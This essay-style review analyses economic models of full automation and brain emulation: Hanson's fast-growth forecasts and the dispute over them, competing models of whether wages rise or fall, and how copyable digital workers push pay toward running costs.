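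At an interest rate of 50 percent, the economy would have to invest about 70 percent of its output. Other models get much slower growth partly because they don't allow such high investment. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, also treats AI agents as perfect substitutes for human labor. In 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with different assumptions, growth averaged 5.8 percent a year, with a median of 4.6 percent. When AI could only assist people, the average was 2.0 percent.

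Sytsma's production function is more favorable to growth than Hanson's because it has constant returns to capital and labor. But his economies spend a fixed share of output on computing hardware, between 0.3 and 10 percent, even if more machine workers would be very profitable. The price of computing falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches 1 percent of its 2025 level. The simulated growth rates are also averages that include early years, when there are few agents. The agents' contribution to growth depended most on how many agents a unit of computing could run and what share of output was invested in computing. In a few simulations, agents added more than 10 percentage points to annual growth. Sytsma presents the scenarios as boundaries for policymakers, not as predictions.

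The sum of the exponents, 0.77, matters even more than the interest rate. When Hanson raises each exponent by 20 percent, which brings the sum to 0.924, and adjusts technology so that growth before machine workers stays the same, the doubling time afterwards drops from 18 months to less than 6. As the sum approaches 1, the divisor in the growth formula approaches zero, and at 1 there is no steady growth rate. Economists often assume constant returns, which means a sum of 1, so Hanson could fairly call his choice conservative. But the model can produce almost any growth rate above 45 percent, depending on this sum, which nobody has measured for an economy of machine workers.

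The model also lets investors produce machines and put them to work instantly. A fixed delay of, say, six months between paying for a machine and using it would make the economy smaller at each date but wouldn't change its steady growth rate. A limit on how fast factories can expand would change that rate, because the machine workforce has to grow 2.2-fold every year. If factories could only double it, about as fast as manufacturers can now add AI chips, output would grow by 40 percent a year instead of 45, and wages would fall by 30 percent instead of 35. That limit changes the forecast only modestly, though a much tighter one would weaken it. The model also ignores wear and tear, which would raise the amount a machine has to earn but leave the growth rates alone as long as the economy could afford the replacements.

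In the model, general technology improves by a steady 1 percent a year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity instead grows by roughly constant amounts, which would mean its percentage growth declines over time. This would have little effect on the fast-growth result, since output would still grow by about 41 percent a year even if general technology did not improve. A similar slowdown in computer improvement would reduce growth far more.

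Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. General technology rises with all the output produced so far, and computer prices fall with all the computers used so far. This makes the model extremely sensitive to small changes in the exponents. Cutting the exponent of human labor from 0.25 to 0.241, and giving the difference to machines, reduces the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates without limit. Computers have very probably taken over more than 1% of the economy's work since 1998 without growth speeding up like this, so those parameter values can't be right. Hanson based his main results on the version with steady technology because it was less dramatic.

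### The dispute over monthly doubling

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson settled on a doubling time of one month. Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), called very fast doubling its "single craziest claim". He considered two arguments Hanson gives for it. One is the extrapolation from earlier growth modes. The other starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long to make, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Hanson concludes that present manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

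Caplan grants that the printer argument has some superficial appeal, but he thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would slow the real economy down, including zoning, other regulation, natural resources and suitable locations. Even the places most welcoming to new technology have many rules, and ems would threaten powerful people. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Before looking at any specific argument, he gives monthly doubling a near-zero probability, and he thinks two weak arguments can't make it likely. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world economy's growth rate.

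Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles did delay those changes, and he expects regulation to delay the em economy too, but he doubts such obstacles could last forever when removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world. He thought Caplan's prior came from intuition and suspected that Caplan would have been just as sure in 1850 that people would never fly. In a later post on the same blog, *Caplan Debate Status*, he wrote that Caplan seemed to accept that standard growth models can predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for human labor. He added that growth rates had twice jumped more than fiftyfold, both times in less than the older economy's doubling time.

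The reply is a good argument against giving such fast growth a near-zero prior probability, since sustained growth of 3 percent a year would have looked absurd to a medieval farmer. It gives less support to a doubling time of one month specifically. Monthly doubling is a continuous growth rate of 832 percent a year, more than 18 times what the model gives with Hanson's main parameters. Reaching that rate by raising the exponents, as he did for his six-month case, would require them to sum to about 0.986. The assumption of instant production also becomes much harder to defend at such speeds, because many factories and power plants now take years to build. The printer argument is meant to address this problem, but a printer is a small part of an economy that also needs mines, chip plants and electricity.

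Caplan's own estimate is also hard to fit into the model. For growth merely to double, from 4.3 to 8.6 percent a year, humans would have to keep about four-fifths of labor's exponent. Machines would then have taken over only about a fifth of human work, measured by its weight in production, although Hanson assumes that ems can do nearly all of it. Caplan could reply that the Cobb-Douglas function understates the effect of bottlenecks. It lets abundant inputs compensate considerably for scarce ones, but if a few slow steps were strictly necessary, they could hold back everything else.

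The evidence from other economists is also divided. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. He found that a wide range of growth models predict this if capital can replace labor effectively enough. The reason is much the same as in Hanson's model, where more output can fund more machine workers, which produce more output. He also took seriously the objections that world output has never grown at close to 30 percent a year and that a few tasks machines can't do might limit growth overall. He judged such growth plausible but far from certain.

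The experts in the most recent survey that Davidson could find were more sceptical. Each thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in output per head would average less than 5 percent a year through 2100. However, they had seen growth data only for the twentieth century and were not asked about advanced AI. Their answers show that Caplan's intuition is common among economists, but it is unclear how many would keep it if they accepted Hanson's premise. If machines could do every job and kept getting cheaper, growth would probably be well above anything in the historical record. The model's growth rate could be 20, 45 or 800 percent a year, depending on the returns to scale and production times it assumes.

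### The projected date of 2025

Hanson cited his study of growth modes to make growth of 45 percent seem less outlandish. The study gave about 2025 as the median date for output to start doubling every one to two years, which means growing by 41 to 100 percent a year. He noted that cheap computers would also have about the raw power of a human brain by then if hardware trends continued.

No such growth has occurred. World output grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, according to the IMF figures in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. All three rates are below the 4.3 percent that the model gives even without machine workers. For the United States, the IMF expects 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027. It credits strong investment in AI infrastructure for most of a slight improvement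 in its outlook, but that improvement is a tenth of a percentage point, far less than a new growth mode would bring.

The miss counts against Hanson's method of dating the change more than against his growth model. A median date leaves a 50% chance that the change comes later, and he warned that the uncertainty was large. His dates also changed between versions. In the 1998 mailing-list discussion *Singularity*, Hal Finney took the first version to suggest a two-year doubling time within the next few decades. The abstract of that study, which Hanson reproduces in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, says "within the next 50 years or so". By December 2000, Hanson had changed this to within the next century.

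The method did not give precise dates. In the May 2000 version, Hanson got different dates depending on which earlier mode he used as a guide and what he assumed the modes had in common. His results included 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and 2067, 2075 and 2120. When he fitted the model using only data up to 1900, it put the changeover to the industrial mode around 2060, forty years later than with the full data, although it got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than those of growth rates.

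In the growth model, machine workers appear when the yearly cost of a computer that can do a person's job, (I + d) × P, drops below that person's wage. The model doesn't give a date for this. Cheap hardware alone isn't enough, because the computer must also be able to do the job.

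## When full automation lowers wages and when it raises them

In Hanson's model, wages end up falling as fast as computer prices. Other economists get falling, constant or rising wages, depending on what they assume. In nearly all their models, full automation, in which machines can do every job more cheaply than humans do it now, greatly increases output and greatly reduces the share of it that human workers receive. The average wage is that share multiplied by output per human worker, so it can rise or fall. If output per human worker grows a hundredfold, the wage rises by two thirds if the share drops from 60 to 1 percent, but falls by five sixths if the share drops to 0.1 percent.

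A falling labor share may already have raised wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that it accounted for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because output rose by more than the share fell. They also estimate that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. The size of the effect is doubtful because their formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result depends on the units used to measure capital. The estimates also concern small changes from today's economy. In the same model, a labor share of zero means a wage of zero for any given amount of capital per worker, so a continued fall in the share would eventually lower wages unless capital also grew.

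### Returns to scale and substitutability

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, sorts the possible effects on wages by the economy's returns to scale and by how well machines can replace people. Returns to scale are constant if doubling all labor and capital doubles output. At present, factories produce very little without people to run them, so adding machines to a fixed human workforce can raise output only up to a limit. Full automation removes that limit because machines can produce everything by themselves. They may still be imperfect substitutes for people, if people and machines can produce more together than separately.

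In Trammell's formulas, K is capital, including robots and computers, and L is human labor. A is the productivity of capital, and B is the productivity of labor. He asks what happens to wages when K becomes very large and B stays the same. The last column of the table uses an example with 100 humans and B = 1, in which AK grows from 100 to 10,000.

| Returns to scale | Machines and humans | Output | Wage | Change in the wage |
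|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Perfect substitutes | √(AK + BL) | B / (2√(AK + BL)) | falls by 86% |
| Constant | Perfect substitutes | AK + BL | B | none |
| Constant | Imperfect substitutes | (√(AK) + √(BL))² | B + √(AKB/L) | rises 5.5-fold |
| Increasing | Perfect substitutes | (AK + BL)² | 2B(AK + BL) | rises 50-fold |

Wages also rise with increasing returns and imperfect substitutes. With decreasing returns and imperfect substitutes, they can rise or fall. So wages reliably fall in only one of the six combinations, the one in Hanson's model. In the third row, the wage rises even though labor's share of output falls from half to 9 percent, because output grows 30-fold.

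Cheap robots can lower wages in a single industry, but they lower wages across the whole economy only if having more workers everywhere makes each worker less productive. If robots flood the market for translation, for example, the price of translation drops and human translators earn less, even though the rest of the economy is unchanged. Many people expect lower wages because they think nobody would hire a person at a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell answers that if a kilowatt-hour could do a day's work, it would be very valuable, and power companies could charge a lot for it. Their gain would not have to come out of anyone's pay.

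These results describe an average worker. If machines complement surgeons but can fully replace everyone else, surgeons' pay rises with the number of machines and other people's pay does not. Trammell notes that almost everyone could lose.

### Robots as additional workers

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. Suppose a country's output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is its stock of tools and L is its workforce, so that it has constant returns to scale. If immigration doubles the workforce, each worker at first has half as many tools, and wages fall by 21 percent. The shortage of tools raises the return on capital by 59 percent, so people invest more. When the stock of tools has also doubled, output is twice what it was and the wage is back to its original level.

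Robots that do the same work as people would have this effect on a larger scale. Robots that do somewhat different work would be like immigrants with different skills. Such immigrants raise the earnings of natives as a whole because the two groups can specialize, although natives whose skills are most like the immigrants' may earn less.

Wages recover only if tools and other capital keep up with the number of workers. Barnett points out that this might not happen. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railroad network would take extensive planning and slow permitting. If machine workers multiplied a hundredfold before any other capital grew, the wage in the example would fall by 78 percent. This is an extreme case because, as Barnett acknowledges, AI could also speed up construction and research. But even a temporary fall could last for much of a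 person's working life.

### Crowding on a fixed amount of land

Investors can build more tools, but the supply of land, minerals and sunlight is limited. If such a fixed factor receives a constant share s of output, multiplying all labor and all other capital by n multiplies the wage by n^(−s). Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5 percent today, with no clear sign of an increase.

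If the inputs that don't grow have a share of 5 percent, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital lowers the wage by only 29 percent, and a millionfold increase cuts it in half. Hanson's exponents sum to 0.77, which leaves a share of 23 percent for those inputs, so a thousandfold increase lowers the wage by 80 percent. His choice of exponents is conservative for forecasting growth but pessimistic for forecasting wages.

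These numbers are based on constant technology. A 41 percent improvement in general technology would offset the effect of the thousandfold crowding on wages, but it would also make it profitable to build more machines, which crowd the land further. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and land receives 5 percent of output, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives long-run growth of 1/0.05 = 20 percent a year in output and capital. Crowding then lowers wages by 0.05 × 20 = 1 percent a year, which cancels the gain from technology, so wages stagnate. Similarly, better plows in the Malthusian valley eventually increased the population but left farmers no better fed.

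Wages can still rise if machines and humans differ enough. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Trammell and Korinek put it at no more than one for labor and capital today, and for perfect substitutes it is infinite. In their model, if only machines improve and land receives 5 percent of output, wages rise as long as the elasticity is below 20. Crowding therefore lowers wages on balance only when machines are very close substitutes for human workers. Brain emulations would be, but AI systems with a different mix of strengths and weaknesses might not be.

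All of this relies on land's share staying constant. If production could hardly do without land, land's share would rise toward 100 percent as machines multiplied, and growth would stop. Trammell and Korinek think a limit this strict is unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use grew in proportion to output, sunlight could cover about 12 doublings of output, which would take about 280 years at the IMF's projected growth rate for 2026, or one year if output doubled every month. Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation only for economies not too far from today's, and Hanson's economy would soon be very far from today's.

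### Robots that draw capital away from people

Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, robots alone produce some goods, and humans with tools produce others:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α × (BL)^(1−α).

Here z is the fraction of capital that serves as tools for humans, and α is the exponent on those tools. A is now the productivity of robots, and B is still the productivity of humans. Returns to scale are constant, and neither kind of production interferes with the other.

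Investors move capital between the two uses until it earns the same in both. If robots become more productive, tools for humans must earn more too, or nobody will invest in them. Because each additional tool is less useful than the last, the return on tools rises only if each human has fewer of them. Working this out gives

wage = (1 − α) × (α/A)^(α/(1−α)) × B.

K does not appear in this formula. All additional capital goes into robots. If α is one third, making robots four times as productive leaves each human with an eighth as many tools and half the wage.

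Wages rise only if human productivity B grows fast enough to make up for this:

growth of B > α/(1 − α) × growth of A.

When α is one third, wages rise only if B, the technology that makes human labor more productive, grows more than half as fast as A, the productivity of robots. In developed countries, B has grown by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, wages would fall if A grew by more than 4 percent a year. Growth in B might also slow. Companies now profit from making labor more productive because labor is scarce, but Trammell and Korinek expect that in an economy that runs mostly on robots, most research would go into improving the robots.

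Trammell writes that people without economics training often forget that crowding requires decreasing returns. Economists, he writes, often forget that capital has several uses and assume that more of it must help workers. In the comments on his post, he said that this diversion of capital to other uses might make him more pessimistic about wages than Barnett. Acemoglu (2025) discusses a similar problem with foreign investment, which standard theory implies should raise wages in the country that receives it. This has not always happened, because more capital often leads firms to adopt methods that rely less on workers.

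The model assumes that tools for humans compete with robots for the same capital but otherwise have little in common with them. If the same improvement in chips or batteries makes both more productive, A and B grow together. If they grow at the same rate, wages rise as long as α is below one half.

### The price of a robot worker

Trammell and Korinek also have a model in which humans and robots do the same jobs with the same tools:

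Y = A × (zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α).

In this formula, A is general technology, and one unit of capital can become θ robots, each of which does the work of one human. A robot therefore costs 1/θ. Investors choose between tools and robots, so a robot has to earn the same return as any other capital of equal value. A human doing the same job earns what the robot earns. Hence

wage = return on capital × 1/θ.

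If a robot costs $200,000 and capital returns 15 percent a year, the robot has to earn $30,000 a year, and so does the human. This is Hanson's rule that the wage equals (I + d) × P, but without d, because owners in Trammell and Korinek's model can turn a robot back into other capital and so lose nothing when newer robots get cheaper.

The more important difference is that Hanson holds the interest rate constant when robots get cheaper, so halving the price of a robot halves the wage. In Trammell and Korinek's model, cheaper robots raise the return on all capital, because the same investment buys a larger workforce. With α at one third, halving the price raises that return by 59 percent. In the example, a robot now costs $100,000, capital returns 23.8 percent and the wage is $23,800, a fall of 21 percent instead of 50 percent.

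Hanson can keep his interest rate constant because he also assumes decreasing returns. As investors add machines, each one earns less, until the return falls back to the rate they demand. With constant returns, adding robots and tools together never makes them less profitable, so nothing brings the return back down.

A rising return softens the fall in wages but doesn't necessarily prevent it. In Trammell and Korinek's model, wages grow at the growth rate of general technology minus α times the growth rate of θ. If α were one third and the price of robots halved every two years, as Hanson assumed for computers, technology would have to improve by almost 12 percent a year to keep wages from falling. Hanson assumed 1 percent. At that rate, wages would fall by about 11 percent a year, compared with 35 percent in his model. If robots stopped getting cheaper, any improvement in technology would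 raise wages.

If α is one third, firms in the model start to use robots once the tools behind each worker are worth more than half the price of a robot. Suppose that a robot costs $200,000 and never gets cheaper. Wages rise as people accumulate tools, until each worker has $100,000 worth. After that, new capital goes into robots and tools in fixed proportions, and accumulating more of it neither raises nor lowers wages.

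If robots suddenly become cheap, wages drop. *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon, 2019) studies an economy in which firms can instantly convert ordinary machines into robots that each replace one worker. Firms do this as soon as it is profitable, which leaves fewer tools for each human or robot worker. The wage falls at once and stays low forever, even though output keeps growing and the interest rate is permanently higher. In the example above, if workers have $100,000 of tools each and the price of a robot suddenly drops to $50,000, tools per worker fall to $25,000 and wages fall by 37 percent. If robots instead make each human more productive, Hoon finds that wages may dip at first but then grow steadily.

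Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, seem to contradict all this. They prove that new technology must raise the average wage if returns to scale are constant, markets are competitive, the interest rate is constant and investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In their simplest case, with one kind of good and one kind of worker,

gain in total wages = gain in output from the technology − capital × rise in the interest rate.

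With a constant interest rate, the last term is zero and workers receive the whole gain. But cheap robots that can replace any worker would raise the interest rate. At the old rate, each additional robot with its tools would earn more than investors require, so investors would keep building robots until the rate rose. Caselli and Manning accept that wages can fall if new technology raises the interest rate. The theorem is therefore a good argument against the view that any labor-saving technology must hurt workers on average, but it doesn't rule out lower wages after full automation.

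With a constant interest rate, wages thus do not fall in Caselli and Manning's proof but can fall in Hanson's model. The results differ because Hanson's model has decreasing returns to scale. Caselli and Manning explain that under such returns new technology raises the total income of fixed factors, which include more than labor. The gains could therefore go to owners of land or scarce minerals instead of workers.

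### Wages while automation is still incomplete

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate the transition from an economy where machines cannot do some essential work to one where they can do all of it. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each task. Over time, machines become able to do increasingly complex tasks. The tasks complement each other, but within any task that machines can do, one unit of capital does the same work as one worker.

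As in Hanson's version with gradual automation, the tasks left to humans become more valuable, but people crowd into fewer of them. If capital stays fixed, wages first rise and then fall. As long as there is more capital in each automated task than labor in each remaining one, human labor is scarce and earns more than capital. Once this is no longer true, some people have to take jobs that machines can also do, and every worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

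Wages can fall well before machines can do everything. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital for each worker, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent and stop falling when machines can do 91 percent of tasks.

When people can save and invest, the effect on wages depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

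| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

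In the two scenarios with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do every task humans can, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, while wages stay at their new low level. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages recover because capital catches up and human labor becomes scarce again in the tasks that machines still can't do.

In this model, faster automation raises wage growth up to a point, then lowers it. Under the simulations' parameters, and with some tasks always left for people, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year makes wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run. When the automation rate is 9 percent, wages grow by 18 percent a year, as fast as capital. At 15 percent, they grow by only 6 percent a year, because capital can't grow fast enough to keep up with automation. Above 18 percent, wages collapse.

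The outlook for wages is much worse when Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor that receives 10 percent of output to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce. The effect is far stronger than the 29 percent fall calculated above for a thousandfold expansion, mainly because general technology doesn't improve in this simulation. Capital stops growing once its return has fallen to the lowest level savers accept, but automation continues. When Korinek and Suh also let machines automate research, technology improves faster and the returns to all factors, including labor, rise.

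As in Hanson's variant with human-only jobs, wages can also keep growing if society reserves enough work for people, such as the work of priests and judges. Trammell and Korinek point out that cars and motorboats replaced horses and sailboats for most purposes, but total spending on horses and sailboats has never come close to zero. This is only mildly reassuring for people who need wages, since the money is now spent on far fewer horses than once pulled carts and plows.

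The calculation of how far wages fall in the AGI scenarios is weak. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that a worker earns about 36 percent of the starting wage after the collapse. They get this figure by fitting a production function to today's economy, in which machines and people complement each other, and then letting automation make them perfect substitutes. Trammell objects that the data don't determine the final wage.

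To see why, suppose that in Trammell and Korinek's version of the production function, each person supplies four times as much effective labor as in the model, and labor has four times the weight in production. At the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and Suh use, the two changes cancel, and the model fits today's economy exactly as well as before. Under perfect substitution they multiply, so the wage after full automation is 16 times as high. If both numbers are instead divided by four, the wage is a sixteenth as high. The same data are therefore consistent with a final wage almost six times the starting one or 2 percent of it.

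Trammell reports that Korinek agreed in discussion that the method had no particular justification, and the two repeat the criticism in their joint review. They still accept in the review that wages would rise at first, and that speeding up the process that has raised wages for centuries might eventually lower them.

The effect of full automation on wages depends on the price of a robot worker, which nobody can read from present data because no such machine exists. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital can replace one worker, and their economy starts with 4.6 units per worker. In effect, a machine that can do any human job costs about 22 percent of the capital that each worker uses today. If it cost much more than that, wages after full automation would be higher.

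### Innovation first, physical limits later

Barnett argues that wages could rise for a long time after full automation and then collapse. While there is much left to invent, a larger population of humans and machines produces more ideas, and everyone can use them. The economy then has increasing returns to scale, and innovation may raise wages faster than crowding lowers them, as it did after the Industrial Revolution.

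But technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As technology approaches its physical limits, innovation slows. Because land, energy and other fixed factors remain scarce, the economy then moves to decreasing returns with perfect substitutes, the one case in Trammell's table where wages reliably fall. Adding more machines lowers wages even if tools and factories grow just as fast. In the Malthusian economy, wages stopped falling at human subsistence. Here they could fall further, because machines that need less energy than people could keep working for less.

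Barnett guesses, without deriving the odds from a model, that wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. His odds allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a reluctance to trust AI with management. He thinks technology is still far from its physical limits, so the 20-year figure probably mostly reflects the nearer danger that machine workers multiply faster than the tools and infrastructure they need.

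The logic of his second stage is hard to dispute, but its timing is very uncertain. At the growth rates of the last century, physical limits would be too remote to affect anyone's plans. If digital workers made the economy double every month, fixed factors could become scarce within a few years, and the question would be whether research could speed up as much.

Some economists reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Suppose that in one hour a machine can write 100 reports or check 50 contracts, while a human can write 1 report or check 5 contracts. The machine is better at both. But the machine gives up two reports for each contract it checks, while the human gives up only a fifth of a report, so total output is highest if the human checks contracts.

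As Barnett points out, comparative advantage guarantees useful work for humans but not a living wage. If a machine checks 50 contracts an hour, a human checks five, and anyone can rent another machine for $1 an hour, nobody will pay more than 2 cents per contract, so the human can earn at most 10 cents an hour. If machines were so scarce that they rented for $1,000 an hour, the same human could earn $100 an hour. The human's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, but the wage differs because the cost of renting another machine differs.

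A low wage in dollars would not matter if everything else became equally cheap. With 10 cents, the human could still buy five contract checks. But food might not become as cheap, because growing it takes land that machine owners might want for computers and power plants. Barnett describes a future in which their demand makes land so expensive that a person's labor no longer buys enough to eat.

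## What subsistence means for a worker that can be copied

No employer will pay a human more for a job than it costs to have a machine do it. The same limit applies to a digital worker's wage, because an employer can replace the worker with an exact copy. Hanson therefore expects competition to push that wage down to subsistence, which for a digital worker is its running cost, made up of hardware rent, energy and cooling. Unlike a farmer's need for food, which changes little from one century to the next, this cost falls whenever computing gets cheaper.

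### How copying lowers a wage

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined a contract lawyer who has become an upload, an older word for an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her savings, spouse or job. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If the wage is well above that level, the copy needs no sponsor, because it can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its salary. Each copy then faces the same choice, and copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest level she would accept for a copy.

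A few such people are enough to bring down the pay of a whole profession. Suppose contract lawyers earn $50,000 a year, and an emulated lawyer costs $1,000 a year in hardware rent, including interest, and $1,000 in energy and cooling. (Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on hardware as on energy and cooling.) Ann would let herself be copied if each copy earned at least $20,000 a year, Ben at $5,000 and Carla at $2,100. Ann and Ben stop copying when the wage drops below their limits. Carla continues until it reaches $2,100, and by then nearly all contract lawyers are copies of her. There are more contract lawyers than before, but most of the original ones have lost their jobs.

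In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson described the wage as the sum of three parts:

wage = hardware and running cost + training cost / number of trained copies + extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

If training a lawyer costs $1 million, each of a thousand copies has to earn back $1,000 over its career, and each of a million only $1. Copying also makes rare talent common. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most of the extra pay for smarter or healthier workers to disappear. Employers who now economize on lawyers would hire more of them and fewer janitors.

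### Cheap copies, willing workers and no limit on numbers

The argument has three premises: copying is cheap, workers compete, and nothing effectively limits their number.

Cheap copying is the easiest assumption to accept, because copying software costs almost nothing. One of Caplan's readers at Econlib asked why anyone would keep an em running after it had finished a task. Hanson answered that in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. But a copy has this knowledge too, so if someone is allowed to copy an experienced em, it is as easy to replace as a beginner. Entering a new profession takes longer. In the 1994 essay, Hanson conceded that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, so a labor market can absorb new workers only gradually.

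A copy also needs a computer, and factories can't make those instantly. A shortage of computers would keep wages high for a while, but the ems would not benefit. If ten million ems want to run and there are only a million suitable computers, they will bid up the rent until it takes nearly everything they earn. Their wage and running cost might both be about $30,000, with the surplus going to the owners of the computers. A human in the same job would earn $30,000 and keep it. As factories add computers, the rent and the wage fall together toward the cost of making and powering another computer. So wages could match running costs almost at once, but running costs might take years to fall.

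The premise about competition, as Hanson states it in the passage Caplan quotes, is that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other. Comments in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggest that the first condition would be easy to meet. It requires only people who would agree to create copies that earn low wages, not people who would give everything to an employer. Egoists who don't care what happens to their copies might agree readily. AI systems with no preferences about being copied don't have to be willing, so their owners can make copies whenever it is profitable.

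The willing workers must also be good at the job. Hanson thinks a thousand scanned people would be enough to supply them. By the time their ems compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to em minds, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. A job that only one of the thousand can do well would be an exception, since no other ems could undercut that person's copies.

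Whether ems are free or enslaved makes little difference to the argument. A slave's owner would keep whatever the slave earned above its running cost, but other owners could also make copies, and competition would remove the surplus. Hanson notes that slavery has offered little profit when free workers earned close to subsistence.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. A shortage of land or electricity doesn't contradict it, because the higher prices become part of the running cost. Wages can stay above running costs only if something stops people from making profitable copies.

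### A floor that falls with the price of computing

In the Malthusian economies of the farming era, population grew until income per head returned to subsistence. Digital workers would multiply in a similar way. When another of Caplan's readers asked what ems would produce, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. Farmers mainly needed food, while ems would need computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

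The main difference between subsistence for ems and for humans is the price of what they need. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, explains that hardware is the main cost of em labor, so subsistence and median wages both fall with the cost of computing. For example, if running an em costs $2,000 a year at first and the cost halves every two years, it will cost $1,000 a year after two years, while food for a human at a constant $5 a day will still cost $1,825 a year.

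| Year | Yearly wage | Days of human food it buys | Years of the worker's own running time it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | 400 | 1 |
| 2 | $1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| 4 | $500 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | $62.50 | 12.5 | 1 |

At first, a human doing the same job earns just enough to buy food for the year. After ten years, a year's wage buys 1/32 as much food, enough to feed a human for less than two weeks, but it still keeps a digital worker running all year. A farmer's subsistence wage always bought about the same amount of food, so a fall like this would soon have killed the workers.

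The 32-fold fall in the wage requires every part of the running cost to keep halving. If only the hardware got cheaper and energy and cooling still cost $1,000, the wage after ten years would be $1,031, about half its starting level. Hanson expects the energy used per computing operation to fall along with the price of hardware. The copying argument doesn't show whether both could keep falling for decades, which depends on physics and engineering.

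Digital workers can also live on less by thinking more slowly. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed over a very wide range. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Book Review* (2016). If an em costs $100 a year at normal speed and has $10 in savings earning 1 percent interest, it can live forever on the ten cents of yearly interest by running at a thousandth of normal speed, experiencing about one week every twenty years. A farmer could not survive on a thousandth of the usual food. An em's running cost is therefore a price per hour of thought, and an em whose wage falls below that price loses its job but can stay alive if it has a little money saved.

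### Restrepo's model of human pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar rule for humans, in which wages converge to the value of the computing power that could replace the worker. His model has two scarce inputs, human skill and compute (the total number of computations that all the economy's computers can perform in a given time). He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

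Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. He suggests food production, energy, science, logistics and national defense as examples. Accessory work can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price doesn't explode. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality and the work of judges and academic economists. (The term comes from Restrepo's July 2025 draft, and the October revision calls it supplementary work.)

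All bottleneck work is eventually automated in this model. If only people did some of it, that work could not expand while machines produced ever more of everything else. Its price would rise until it was worth spending compute on it. From then on,

wage = A × c,

where A is the output that one more unit of compute adds and c is the compute needed to do the worker's job. Suppose that A is $50 a year, and that it takes 100 units of compute to replace a bookkeeper and 1,000 to replace a nurse. Someone who can do both jobs would earn $5,000 as a bookkeeper and $50,000 as a nurse. People therefore earn most in the work that is hardest for computers, even though computers do that work too.

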